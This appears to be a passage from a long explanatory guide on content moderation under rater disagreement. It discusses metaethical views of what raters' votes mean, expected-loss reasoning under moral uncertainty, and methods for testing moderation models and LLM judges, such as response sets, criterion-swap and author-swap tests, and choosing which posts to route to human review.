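| The public's judgement | Most users would remove it | A platform ought to do what most people who share it want |
| The targeted group's judgement | Most of the group would keep it | Those who understand a post best, or have most at stake, ought to have more say |
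| The written policy | It falls under an exception | A platform ought to apply its stated rules until it changes them |
| A community's own standard | The forum's members accept it | People may set the rules for speech whose effects they bear |
| Human rights law | Removal would protect nobody's rights | A platform ought to restrict speech only for reasons the law recognises |
| Public deliberation | Participants adopted a principle that covers it | A platform ought to follow principles that come from a fair process |

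*The Specification Trap* objects that assuming a premise like these and filling in the details with data only moves the gap elsewhere. That is true, but people can then see the gap. A user who loses a vote can dispute the premise that the majority ought to decide, even though they can't dispute the count.

### Words that describe and evaluate

A single word in a policy or labelling form can imply this premise without stating it. Calling a post "demeaning" both describes what it does to someone and criticises it. Philosophers follow Bernard Williams in calling such concepts, including "toxic", "rude" and "cruel", thick. Thin concepts, such as "bad" and "wrong", evaluate without describing much.

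Philippa Foot argued that thick words can bridge the gap between "is" and "ought". She thought that someone who accepts that a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude, and calling it rude condemns it. The usual reply is that the same reasoning would work for words whose values many people reject, such as "lewd". If a post is an overt sexual display, it would follow that the post is lewd and therefore bad in some way. But a person can agree that it is an overt sexual display and see nothing wrong with it.

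Even if Foot is right, a moderation system also has to determine whether a post should be removed. A demeaning post may be bad in one way and still worth keeping, for example because a historian is quoting it.

Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone can separate the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept. John McDowell argued that an outsider who did not understand a community's values could not learn to apply its thick words correctly to new cases. Some philosophers conclude that such a word has no separate descriptive part. Others, including Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, think the parts are distinct but the description is incomplete. On their analysis, calling a distribution of goods "just" means saying that it is good because of some features of how it distributes things, without specifying those features. Even on this view, an outsider could not pick out the just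 distributions without knowing what the community values.

This dispute matters for platforms that have raters label a post's features before judging the post. The method can separate description from judgement when the feature is "contains a listed slur" or "gives a home address". If the feature is "demeaning", raters use their values in the first step. That is true on both Elstein and Hurka's analysis and McDowell's, so a platform can decide whose values should guide that label without settling the dispute.

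Raters may also reject the label they are asked to apply. Someone who disagrees with the sexual morality behind "chaste" will often avoid calling a person either chaste or not chaste, because both seem to accept that morality. Likewise, a rater who sees nothing wrong with blasphemy might not want to say whether a post is "blasphemous". If the form allows only yes or no, a "no" could mean that the post lacks the feature or that the rater rejects the label.

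A platform could reduce this confusion by asking raters separately about the words used, whether they demean anyone, and whether the post should come down. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) is a partial precedent because its annotation guide has a separate category for thin moral language. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) suggests that software could more easily judge the aspects of hate speech on which raters vary less. But low variation does not show that the raters are right, because they may share the same values.

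### Votes as fallible evidence

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If "the platform should remove this post" is such a claim, raters who split six to four on it cannot all be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) compares this kind of disagreement to a dispute over the age of the Earth. The votes are then evidence about which side is right, and the strength of that evidence depends on how reliable the raters are.

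Suppose that keeping and removing the post are equally likely to be right before anyone votes, and that each rater independently chooses correctly with probability a. Then

odds that removal is right = (a / (1 − a)) ^ (votes to remove − votes to keep)

If every rater is right 60% of the time, a 6 to 4 vote for removal gives odds of 1.5² = 2.25 to 1, or a 69% probability, that removal is right. But if members of the group the slur names are right 70% of the time and the other raters do no better than guessing, only the members' votes are evidence. Their 3 to 1 vote to keep the post gives an 84% probability that keeping it is right. A realist could therefore treat the same ten votes as evidence against removal.

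Nobody can check raters against known correct answers, but raters who often disagree cannot all be highly reliable. In Chance and colleagues' study of reclaimed slurs, group members agreed so little that each would have been right only about 62% to 73% of the time, assuming half the posts deserved reporting and members erred independently.

Realists also have to explain why moral disagreement persists. They often attribute it to factual mistakes, self-interest, prejudice or too little reflection, all of which could affect raters. Some cases are harder to explain this way. Psychologists have linked certain kinds of violence among White people in the American South to a culture that permits harsh responses to minor insults. John Doris and colleagues tentatively argue that ignorance of the facts does not explain why values differ there.

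The problem is sharpest when the people who disagree are equally well placed to judge. Two experienced moderators of the same forum might know its rules and have read the whole conversation, yet make opposite decisions, which would appear in Alipour and colleagues' logs. Sarah McGrath argues that your belief isn't knowledge if someone denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than that you are. Conciliationists say that both moderators should become less confident. Defenders of steadfastness say that each may sometimes keep their view. They can add that philosophers also disagree about conciliationism, so conciliationists seem to have a reason to give up their own position.

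Even if conciliationism is correct, it implies only that neither moderator knows the answer now, and they could perhaps still find out. McGrath also treats an unusual view as a reason not to count the person who holds it as an equal. This would be risky in moderation, because the one rater who disagrees with nine others may be the only one who knows how a particular group uses a word.

Realists can also accept that some posts have no correct answer. A term like "demeaning" may be too vague to settle a case, or there may be no way to rank free expression against protection from insult. Critics reply that competent people would notice that a question had no answer and would not hold firm views on it. Raters' votes cannot show whether the critics are right when the form offers only "remove" and "keep", because raters have no way to report that neither answer is correct.

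Critics of realism object that a correct answer gives a platform no guidance if nobody can check it. Realists' best reply is that people in medicine and criminal justice also act on fallible evidence. If the six raters may be mistaken, the platform has a reason to check what they knew about the post's author, which it would not have if their majority vote were what made removal right.

### Right by one group's norms

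The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* defines moral relativism as the view that moral truth or justification depends on a culture or society. Relativism differs from moral scepticism, which denies that anyone has moral knowledge. A relativist could say that leaving up the post with the self-applied slur is right by the norms of the group the slur names and wrong by those of the other raters. The overall 6 to 4 vote mixes these norms, so the separate votes within each part of the pool, 3 to 1 and 5 to 1, are more useful.

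The simplest form of relativism treats each rater as only reporting their own attitude. All ten reports can then be true, and the raters don't disagree, although they plainly seem to. A more sophisticated version holds that they are all judging the same claim, but that its truth depends on the standards of whoever assesses it. A group member can then say that the six raters are wrong, while an outsider with different standards can say that the other four are.

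That seems to leave a platform with two answers and no way to choose. The relativist can reply that a post appears in a particular place, often a forum with its own norms, and that the forum's members can misapply those norms. Three raters might vote to remove a post because they forgot an exception that everyone in the forum, including them, accepts. So under relativism, a majority can still be wrong, even in its own community.

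This reply is weaker when people with different norms share a feed, because someone must then decide whose norms apply, and relativism doesn't settle that. A group may also have no settled norm, which would explain the low agreement on reclaimed slurs just as well as unreliable raters would.

### Votes as attitudes

Expressivists think that moral judgements express attitudes, such as disapproval, rather than beliefs about moral facts. On this view, a rater who votes to remove a slur is expressing opposition to leaving it up. Raters who vote differently still disagree, because the platform cannot both remove the slur and leave it up in the same place.

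R. M. Hare defended a related view by imagining communities that call quite different things good, for different reasons, but all use the word to commend. If "good" referred to whatever each community applied it to, they would be talking past each other. Yet they seem to disagree, which Hare explained by saying that they recommend different things. Two groups of raters with different criteria for an "acceptable" post would be in a similar position. Realists can reply that the groups may refer to the same property even though one of them makes serious mistakes about it. Expressivists also face McDowell's argument about thick concepts, but Blomberg (2007) contends in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* that critics who use it assume too much about what expressivists must accept.

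Even if votes only express attitudes, moderation need not be a contest that the larger side wins, because people can have reasons to change their attitudes. A rater who wants the post removed because she thinks the author is mocking the group may change her mind when she learns that he belongs to it. A rater who excuses reclaimed slurs from his own group but not from others can be asked to explain the difference. Expressivists can also oppose majority rule, since their view does not imply that the attitudes of six raters should override those of four.

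### Deciding while unsure

A platform can't wait for philosophers to agree. One proposal is to treat uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about facts, by weighing how likely each mistake is and how much it would cost. Suppose that the probability that removal is right is 0.4, a wrongful removal costs 2, and wrongly leaving the post up costs 5:

expected loss from removing = 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

expected loss from leaving the post up = 0.4 × 5 = 2.0

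Removing the post has the lower expected loss, even though it is probably the wrong decision. With these losses, the platform should remove the post whenever the probability that removal is right exceeds 2/7, about 29%.

A rival rule is to choose the option most likely to be right, which here means keeping the post. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a case that counts against that rule. A doctor has three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it but not cure it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure the patient and the other will kill him, and she cannot tell which. She should prescribe drug A, although it is certainly not the best of the three.

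A warning screen could play the same role in moderation. If its loss is 0.8 when the post should stay up and 1.5 when it should come down, its expected loss is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.08. This is lower than the expected loss from removing the post or leaving it up without a warning, although the screen is never the best choice in hindsight.

The calculation requires the probability that removal is right, which is not the same as the share of raters who vote for it. By the realist's formula, if raters are each right 60% of the time, a 6 to 4 vote for removal gives a 69% probability that removal is right. A 600 to 400 vote among such raters gives a probability of almost 100%, although the share is still 60%.

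A model's uncertainty is not a substitute for measuring human disagreement either. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that the two can be negatively correlated, so a platform that sends only the model's uncertain cases to people could miss disputed satire and reclaimed slurs.

It is also unclear what the 0.4 would measure if realism is false. A relativist could treat it as the probability that a particular community's norms require removal. An expressivist has more difficulty, because being unsure whether a post is wrong seems different from mildly disapproving of it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) bases a chapter on papers about expressivism and moral certainty.

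The losses assigned to the two errors are just as disputed, and people who disagree about the post are likely to disagree about them too. Someone who cares more about free expression might swap them, assigning 5 to wrongful removal and 2 to wrongly leaving the post up. Removing the post would then have an expected loss of 3.0 and leaving it up 0.8, so leaving it up would be the better choice. With the loss for wrongly leaving the post up still at 5, removal is the better choice only if the loss for wrongful removal is below about 3.3.

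Different moral views may not measure these losses in a common unit. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018) defends this kind of calculation only for moral views whose stakes are measurable and comparable with one another. A view on which a wrongful removal violates an absolute right may not meet that condition. If the platform gave such a view a 1% probability and a loss of 1,000, the view would add 10 to the expected loss from removal and overwhelm everything else. Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, traces both problems to how these rules assign values. He proposes asking how much the person deciding would want each option if a given theory were true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. A platform would then have to decide whose desires to use.

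Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman reject this approach. They argue that what people ought to do depends on the true moral principles, not on their beliefs about those principles. Harman adds that moral ignorance is no excuse. This view may be right about blame, but a platform that doesn't know the true principles can't act on it.

The calculation is most useful for testing how much a disagreement matters. If the decision stays the same across every estimate of probability and harm that the parties consider reasonable, the platform can act without settling their dispute. If the decision changes, the parties can see which estimate changes it and focus their discussion there.

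### Choices that survive the dispute

Whichever view is true, platforms should give raters the relevant facts before asking for a verdict, since realists, relativists and expressivists all accept that moral disputes often begin with factual ones. Platforms should also state why a given label justifies removing a post, because none of these views implies that a vote count alone is enough to justify removal.

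Users should be able to contest decisions, as Talat and colleagues argue. For a realist, an appeal can expose a mistake. For a relativist, it can show that the platform has misread a community's norms, and for an expressivist, it lets people try to change each other's attitudes. An appeal is worth more if the platform can still undo the decision, which is a reason to use temporary or partial measures on contested posts when waiting would not endanger anyone.

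Platforms should also keep individual votes and record which group each rater belongs to, with safeguards for privacy. A realist needs these records to estimate reliability, a relativist to tell one group's norms from another's, and an expressivist to see whose objections a decision overrides.

The value of hiring more raters depends on which view is right. If realism is right, a larger pool can cancel out random errors but not shared ones. If relativism is right, a larger pool gives a more precise estimate of a community's norms only if the new raters belong to that community. If expressivism is right, the platform can measure support more precisely, but it still has to decide how much that support should count.

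## How to test a moderation system when raters disagree

After choosing a standard, a platform still has to check whether its system meets that standard. Suppose it tests the system on 100 posts. On 70 of them, three possible standards (the majority view of the public, the written policy and the majority view of the targeted group) all require the same decision, and the system makes that decision on 68. The other 30 posts are contested, and the three standards often require different decisions.

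| Target | Right on uncontested posts (of 70) | Right on contested posts (of 30) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public majority | 68 | 21 | 89 |
| Written policy | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Targeted group's majority | 68 | 9 | 77 |

The system's decisions are the same in every row. A developer who reports only that it is 89% accurate has adopted the public's judgement as the target, perhaps without noticing. On the 30 contested posts, a coin toss would match any of the standards about 15 times. The system matches the policy and the group's judgement less often than that, which a reader could not tell from its overall scores of 80% and 77%.

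The scores also depend on how many contested posts the test contains. If the system kept the same accuracy on each kind of post, its scores would be:

| Contested share of the test | Public | Policy | Targeted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.8 | 94.3 | 93.8 |
| 30% | 89.0 | 80.0 | 77.0 |
| 60% | 80.9 | 62.9 | 56.9 |

The choice of target can change which of two systems a platform buys, even when few posts in the test are contested. A rival system gets all 70 uncontested posts right and, on the contested posts, matches the public's judgement 17 times and the policy 22 times. It therefore scores 87 against the public's judgement and 92 against the policy, so it scores lower than the first system on one target and much higher on the other.

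### Scoring against individual raters

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) showed early on, in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, that standard scores overstate performance. They estimated how often raters would contradict themselves if they saw the same item again, and used this to separate each rater's stable opinion from noise. They then scored classifiers against those individual opinions instead of the majority vote. For comment toxicity, ROC AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73. ROC AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance.

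Better engineering could not recover all of that drop, because no single decision can match the opinions of raters who disagree. The lower figure is a better guide to how many people will think the system is wrong than to how much its developers could improve it. Using it also assumes that the system should match each rater's opinion, which makes sense if the standard is the public's judgement but not if it is a written policy.

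Later work has kept the raters' labels separate and changed the measure to fit how much they disagree. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) used 300 posts that TikTok had removed, all about a 2024 state election in Germany. Raters answered five yes-or-no questions about each post. They agreed fairly well on whether it was political (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81) and whether it concerned the state of Saxony (0.74). They agreed less on whether it was meant to amuse or provoke (0.55), whether it was intolerant (0.48) and whether it encouraged reflection (0.38).

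For the first two questions, the researchers scored six models against the majority vote. For the other three, they ran each model five times per post and compared its answers with the raters' using the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (model's share of "yes" answers − raters' share of "yes" answers)²

If 60% of raters call a post intolerant and the model does so in all five runs, the post adds (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 to the total before averaging. If the model calls the post intolerant in three of the five runs, the post adds nothing. Lower scores are better.

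| Brier score for intolerance | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The largest models did best or nearly best on the two questions that raters agreed about. On intolerance, the question closest to moderation, the medium-sized models matched the spread of human answers more closely. A program that answered 0.5 for every post could never score worse than 0.25, so it would have beaten the largest Gemma model. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them more confident, so they give the same answer in every run even when people are split. The largest Qwen model, however, did best on both questions about entertainment.

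The researchers grouped questions, rather than posts, by how much the raters agreed, so a post that every rater called intolerant still counts towards the disagreement results. Some of the disagreement may also be error, because the raters had guidelines to follow. A model that reproduced their answers perfectly would reproduce any errors too, so matching the raters is a poor goal if the target is a written policy.

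### When a rater would accept either answer

Even separate labels can lose information, because each rater may have been unsure. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in tests of "judge" models, which are language models that rate text in place of people. A rater may think a comment is toxic on one reasonable reading of the instructions and harmless on another. If the form allows only one answer, which the researchers call forced choice, the rater has to pick one, and the data don't show that the other was also acceptable.

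The alternative is to ask for a response set, meaning every answer the rater considers reasonable. For toxicity, this can be "toxic", "not toxic" or both. Consider two invented posts, and assume that raters who would accept either answer choose at random when they have to pick one:

| | Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept either | Choose "toxic" if forced | Include "toxic" in their set |
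|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First post | 40% | 30% | 30% | 55% | 70% |
| Second post | 55% | 45% | 0% | 55% | 55% |

Forced choice gives the same result for both posts, so a platform that wanted to hide a post when at least 60% of raters thought "toxic" was a reasonable answer could not tell that it should hide the first and leave the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that infinitely many distributions of response sets fit the same forced choices unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several answers seem right.

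This would matter less if people and models settled their doubts in the same way, but they may not. Suppose that on 20 posts out of 100, people think both answers are reasonable and choose "not toxic" when forced. Two judge models get the other 80 posts right and treat these 20 differently:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers it accepts on the 20 posts | Either | Only "not toxic" |
| Its forced choice on the 20 posts | "Toxic" | "Not toxic" |
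| Agreement with people's forced choices | 80% | 100% |
| Agreement with people on whether "toxic" is reasonable | 100% | 80% |

A platform that wanted to catch every post that could reasonably be read as toxic would miss 20 posts with Judge B and none with Judge A, even though Judge B looks perfect in a standard test.

The researchers compared measures of agreement by the models each would lead a developer to choose. Some, such as Cohen's kappa, compare a single winning answer per item. Others compare the full split of forced choices. The measure they propose compares response sets:

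error = average over posts of the sum, for each answer, of (share of the model's sets that include it − share of people's sets that include it)²

In tests with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, choosing a judge model by forced-choice agreement gave results up to 31% worse than choosing it by response sets. In an earlier version of the paper, which tested eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first for toxicity by forced choice and Mistral Small ranked seventh. By response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions to allow or suppress comments were 30% less consistent with people's.

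These rankings depend on an assumption about the human raters. The datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues modelled what the raters' response sets might have been. They varied how often a rater who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, over the range they had measured in the models. When this rate was low, measures that compare the full split did almost as well as response sets. The gap became clear only when the rate reached about 20% to 30%. Finding out how far standard tests mislead on real moderation data would require asking raters for response sets.

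In the experiments, collecting both kinds of answer for about 100 items was enough to correct most of the distortion in the rest. A platform can also add a "both are reasonable" option, or give raters a rule for resolving doubt, such as "if in doubt, keep the post".

Response sets can also help a platform choose between standards, because they distinguish two cases that could both appear as a 50–50 split under forced choice. If half the raters accept only "remove" and half accept only "keep", either decision will seem wrong to half of them, so the platform has to decide whose judgement counts. If every rater accepts both answers, the platform can make either decision without favouring some raters over others.

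### Changing only the rule

When the target is a written policy, the system should change its decision if a change in the policy requires it to. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, built a test of this called DECO. They gave four models the same texts under three separate criteria:

- The appearance criterion covers prominent offensive language, but not mild, joking or quoted uses.
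- The intention criterion covers an author's harmful attitude, but not criticism or neutral reporting.
- The demonstration criterion covers usable instructions for causing harm, but not requests for them.

Asking how to kill a person and get away with it violates the intention criterion but not the demonstration criterion, because the question contains no instructions. Llama 3.1 marked the question unsafe under both criteria.

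Measuring accuracy on one criterion at a time can hide this failure. A model that always answers "unsafe" is right half the time on texts that break only one of two criteria, yet it never gets both answers right for the same text. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted a pair as correct only if the model gave the right label under both criteria, and separately reported results for pairs that needed different labels.

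The contrast was sharpest on Toxic-Chat, a dataset of real conversations between users and AI systems. The four models were 90% to 94% accurate against the dataset's original labels, which merge all kinds of harm. But when the intention and demonstration criteria required different labels, the models got both labels right only 6% to 17% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. On the other three datasets, they got both right 22% to 53% of the time for the same two criteria. The models were usually better at distinguishing offensive wording from intent or instructions, though they often flagged language that the appearance criterion excused.

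Some of the models' apparent errors may be errors in the reference labels. GPT-4.1 scored each text on six features, such as hostile wording and step-by-step detail, without seeing the criteria, and fixed rules turned those scores into labels. Five people with research backgrounds in language processing then labelled 200 of the texts, and their majority label matched the derived one 84% of the time for intention and 98% for demonstration. If those mismatches were independent, a model that always followed the human majority would get about 82% of pairs right (0.84 × 0.98), so label errors of that size cannot explain a result of 17% or less. However, the human labellers agreed with each other only 71% of the time about intention. The models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also no longer the newest.

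A platform could run the same kind of test on its own policy. It would give the system the post from the ten-rater case twice, once with a rule that bans the slur outright and once with a rule that makes an exception for self-reference. The system should remove the post under the first rule and keep it under the second. If it keeps the post both times, it isn't following the policy, even if keeping it seems considerate.

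Zhang and colleagues distinguish whether a model applies a criterion from whether anyone should apply it, and they test only the first. Their test also leaves out the speaker's identity, which needs a separate test.

### Changing only the author

A matched identity test uses two copies of a post that differ only in who appears to have written it. Davidson's experiment varied the author along with five other features, but a platform can just swap the name and photo and compare the two decisions.

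A pass mark of no changes suits posts such as a complaint about work, but it may be wrong for reclaimed slurs. Suppose a system changes its decision on 60 of 100 matched pairs that contain one, and that the targets would require these numbers of changes:

| Target | Pairs on which the right decision changes | Fewest pairs the system can have wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that bans the word outright | 0 | 60 |
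| Targeted group's majority | 40 | 20 |
| Public majority | 70 | 10 |

The last column is the difference between the target's number of changes and the system's 60. The true number of errors may be higher, because the system could change its decision on the wrong pairs or in the wrong direction. A tester should therefore count a pair as correct only if both decisions match the target, as in DECO.

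This requires target labels for both versions. If the standard is based on people's views, different raters should see each version, because someone who sees both will probably guess the test's purpose and may answer more consistently than usual. The tester also needs several names and photos for each identity, because a single name might suggest an age or social class as well as a race.

The tester should also check whether the system makes the same decision each time it sees the same item. If changing the author changes 5 decisions out of 100, the tester should run the same 100 items twice with the author unchanged. If about 5 decisions differ between those runs, the change of author may not have caused any of the original 5 changes.

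### Choosing which posts to send to people

Once a moderation system is running, platforms usually use the model's confidence to decide which posts people should review. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* describes a test of this approach on 142,658 comments, each labeled with the share of raters who had called it toxic. The test used a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text.

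The model's confidence was almost unrelated to how much raters disagreed. A comment from the most disputed quarter had a 46% chance of getting a higher uncertainty score than another comment, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. The model gave one sarcastic comment a 96% probability of being toxic, although only 30% of raters had called it toxic.

A better signal came from the model's estimates of the probability that each comment was a threat, an insult, obscene and so on, for six features in all. People were more likely to disagree about a comment when more of these estimates were near 50%, and using this signal raised the 46% to 75%. But the advantage disappeared on a second dataset, which covered hate speech rather than toxicity. Some classifiers built specifically for toxicity didn't need the extra estimates, because their ordinary confidence already tracked disagreement.

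Disputed comments are not always the best use of reviewers' time. The study assumed that leaving up a toxic comment costs 5, removing a harmless one costs 1 and asking a person costs 0.5. Treating the raters' share as the probability that the comment is toxic gives these expected costs:

| Share of raters who call it toxic | Leave up | Remove | Ask a person | Saving from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
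| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| 17% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.50 | None |

With these costs, the platform gains most from having a person review comments that about a sixth of raters call toxic. When raters are evenly split, removing the comment costs the same as asking a person to review it. In the test, using the model's confidence to choose comments for human review reduced costs more than using the six features, which did about as well as choosing at random.

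That success was partly luck. The model flagged too much, so when it gave a comment a 50% probability of being toxic, only about 24% of raters had called it toxic, which happened to be near the point where review saves most. A better-calibrated model or different costs could remove the advantage. The calculation also treats disagreement over values as a probability of error, so it suits a platform that wants to avoid costly mistakes better than one that wants to find posts people disagree about how to handle.

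Another option is to prompt a model to judge each post from several perspectives, such as a member of the targeted group, an outsider and a forum moderator, and send the post to people when the answers differ. This is closer to what a platform wants to know when people's norms conflict, but the answers are only the model's guesses about those people, and such guesses were unreliable in Borah and colleagues' study of etiquette. If the model misinterprets a reclaimed slur in the same way from every perspective, its answers will match and nobody will review the post. A platform should check the model's answers against votes from the people they are meant to represent.

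The length of a model's reasoning is a third signal. In Davidson's follow-up experiment with reasoning models, people took 31% longer over difficult pairs of posts, and the models' reasoning was 51% to 306% longer. Because this increase varied so much, a platform would need a separate cut-off for each model. The signal also measures difficulty, which is different from disagreement. Raters may think hard about an obscure reference and reach the same answer, or judge a slur instantly and disagree. Davidson's data has only one human judgement per pair, so it cannot show whether the models reasoned longer about posts that raters would disagree on.

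None of these signals would reliably catch a post that a model misjudges quickly and confidently. Platforms should also send raters a random sample of the posts that no signal selected. If raters split on 8 posts in a sample of 100, roughly 8% of the unselected posts are contested, though with a sample that small the true figure could easily be 4% or 15%.

### A procedure for testing

The order of the following steps matters, because a developer who sees the scores first can choose the target that flatters the system.

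1. Name the target. The platform should write down whose judgement or which text makes a decision right, including which country's public or which version of the policy. It should also say what happens when that standard gives no clear answer.

2. Justify the target. The platform should explain why this standard ought to govern these posts, and let the people affected object. In the opening example, a developer who skipped this step could report 89 when the best-justified target gave 77.

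3. Collect labels that fit the target. Labels from an existing dataset will usually answer some other question.

| Target | Who should label | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The public's judgement | A representative sample of the stated public | Should the platform remove this post? |
| The targeted group's judgement | Enough members of the group to show how it divides | Should the platform remove this post? |
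| The written policy | Trained reviewers with the full text and context | Does this post break the rule, and which part? |
| A community's own standard | Members of that community, not only its moderators | Does this post belong here? |
| Human rights law | Reviewers trained in the three-part test | Which aim would removal serve, and would anything milder work? |
| Public deliberation | People who took part, or reviewers applying their principles | What do the agreed principles require here? |

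In every case, raters should be able to say that more than one answer is reasonable. Some raters should judge a few posts twice, so that the platform can estimate how much of the disagreement comes from individual raters being inconsistent.

4. Report results by group and by contestedness. The platform should give separate scores for contested and uncontested posts, and for posts by and about each group, along with the matched tests. It should include extra contested posts, because 30 are too few. Matching the policy on 12 of 30 is a score of 40% with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 contested posts, and as many again for every group that needs its own result. The platform can then weight the scores by how common each kind of post is to estimate performance on ordinary traffic.

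5. Separate a failure to meet the target from a badly chosen target. For each contested post the system gets wrong, reviewers should ask what the target requires and then, as a separate question, whether it should require that. They should ask the second question about a sample of the correct decisions too, since a system can follow a bad rule perfectly.

In the opening example, the system matches the written policy on 12 contested posts and departs from it on 18. It matches the public's majority on 21, so at least 9 of those matches are among the 18 departures. From the score alone, we can't tell whether the system is reproducing popular opinion on those posts when it should be applying the policy, or whether the policy needs changing.

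| | The target is well chosen | The target is badly chosen |
|---|---|---|
| The system meets it | Keep both, and continue testing | Change the target, then retest |
| The system misses it | Fix the system | Change the target before fixing the system |

The bottom-right case is the easiest to mishandle. Suppose a platform bans a slur outright and its system keeps leaving up posts by members of the targeted group who use the word for themselves. The test correctly records these decisions as errors. If engineers retrain the system to fix them, its score will rise, but it will also remove more of the group's harmless posts. Before retraining, the platform should decide whether it still wants the ban.
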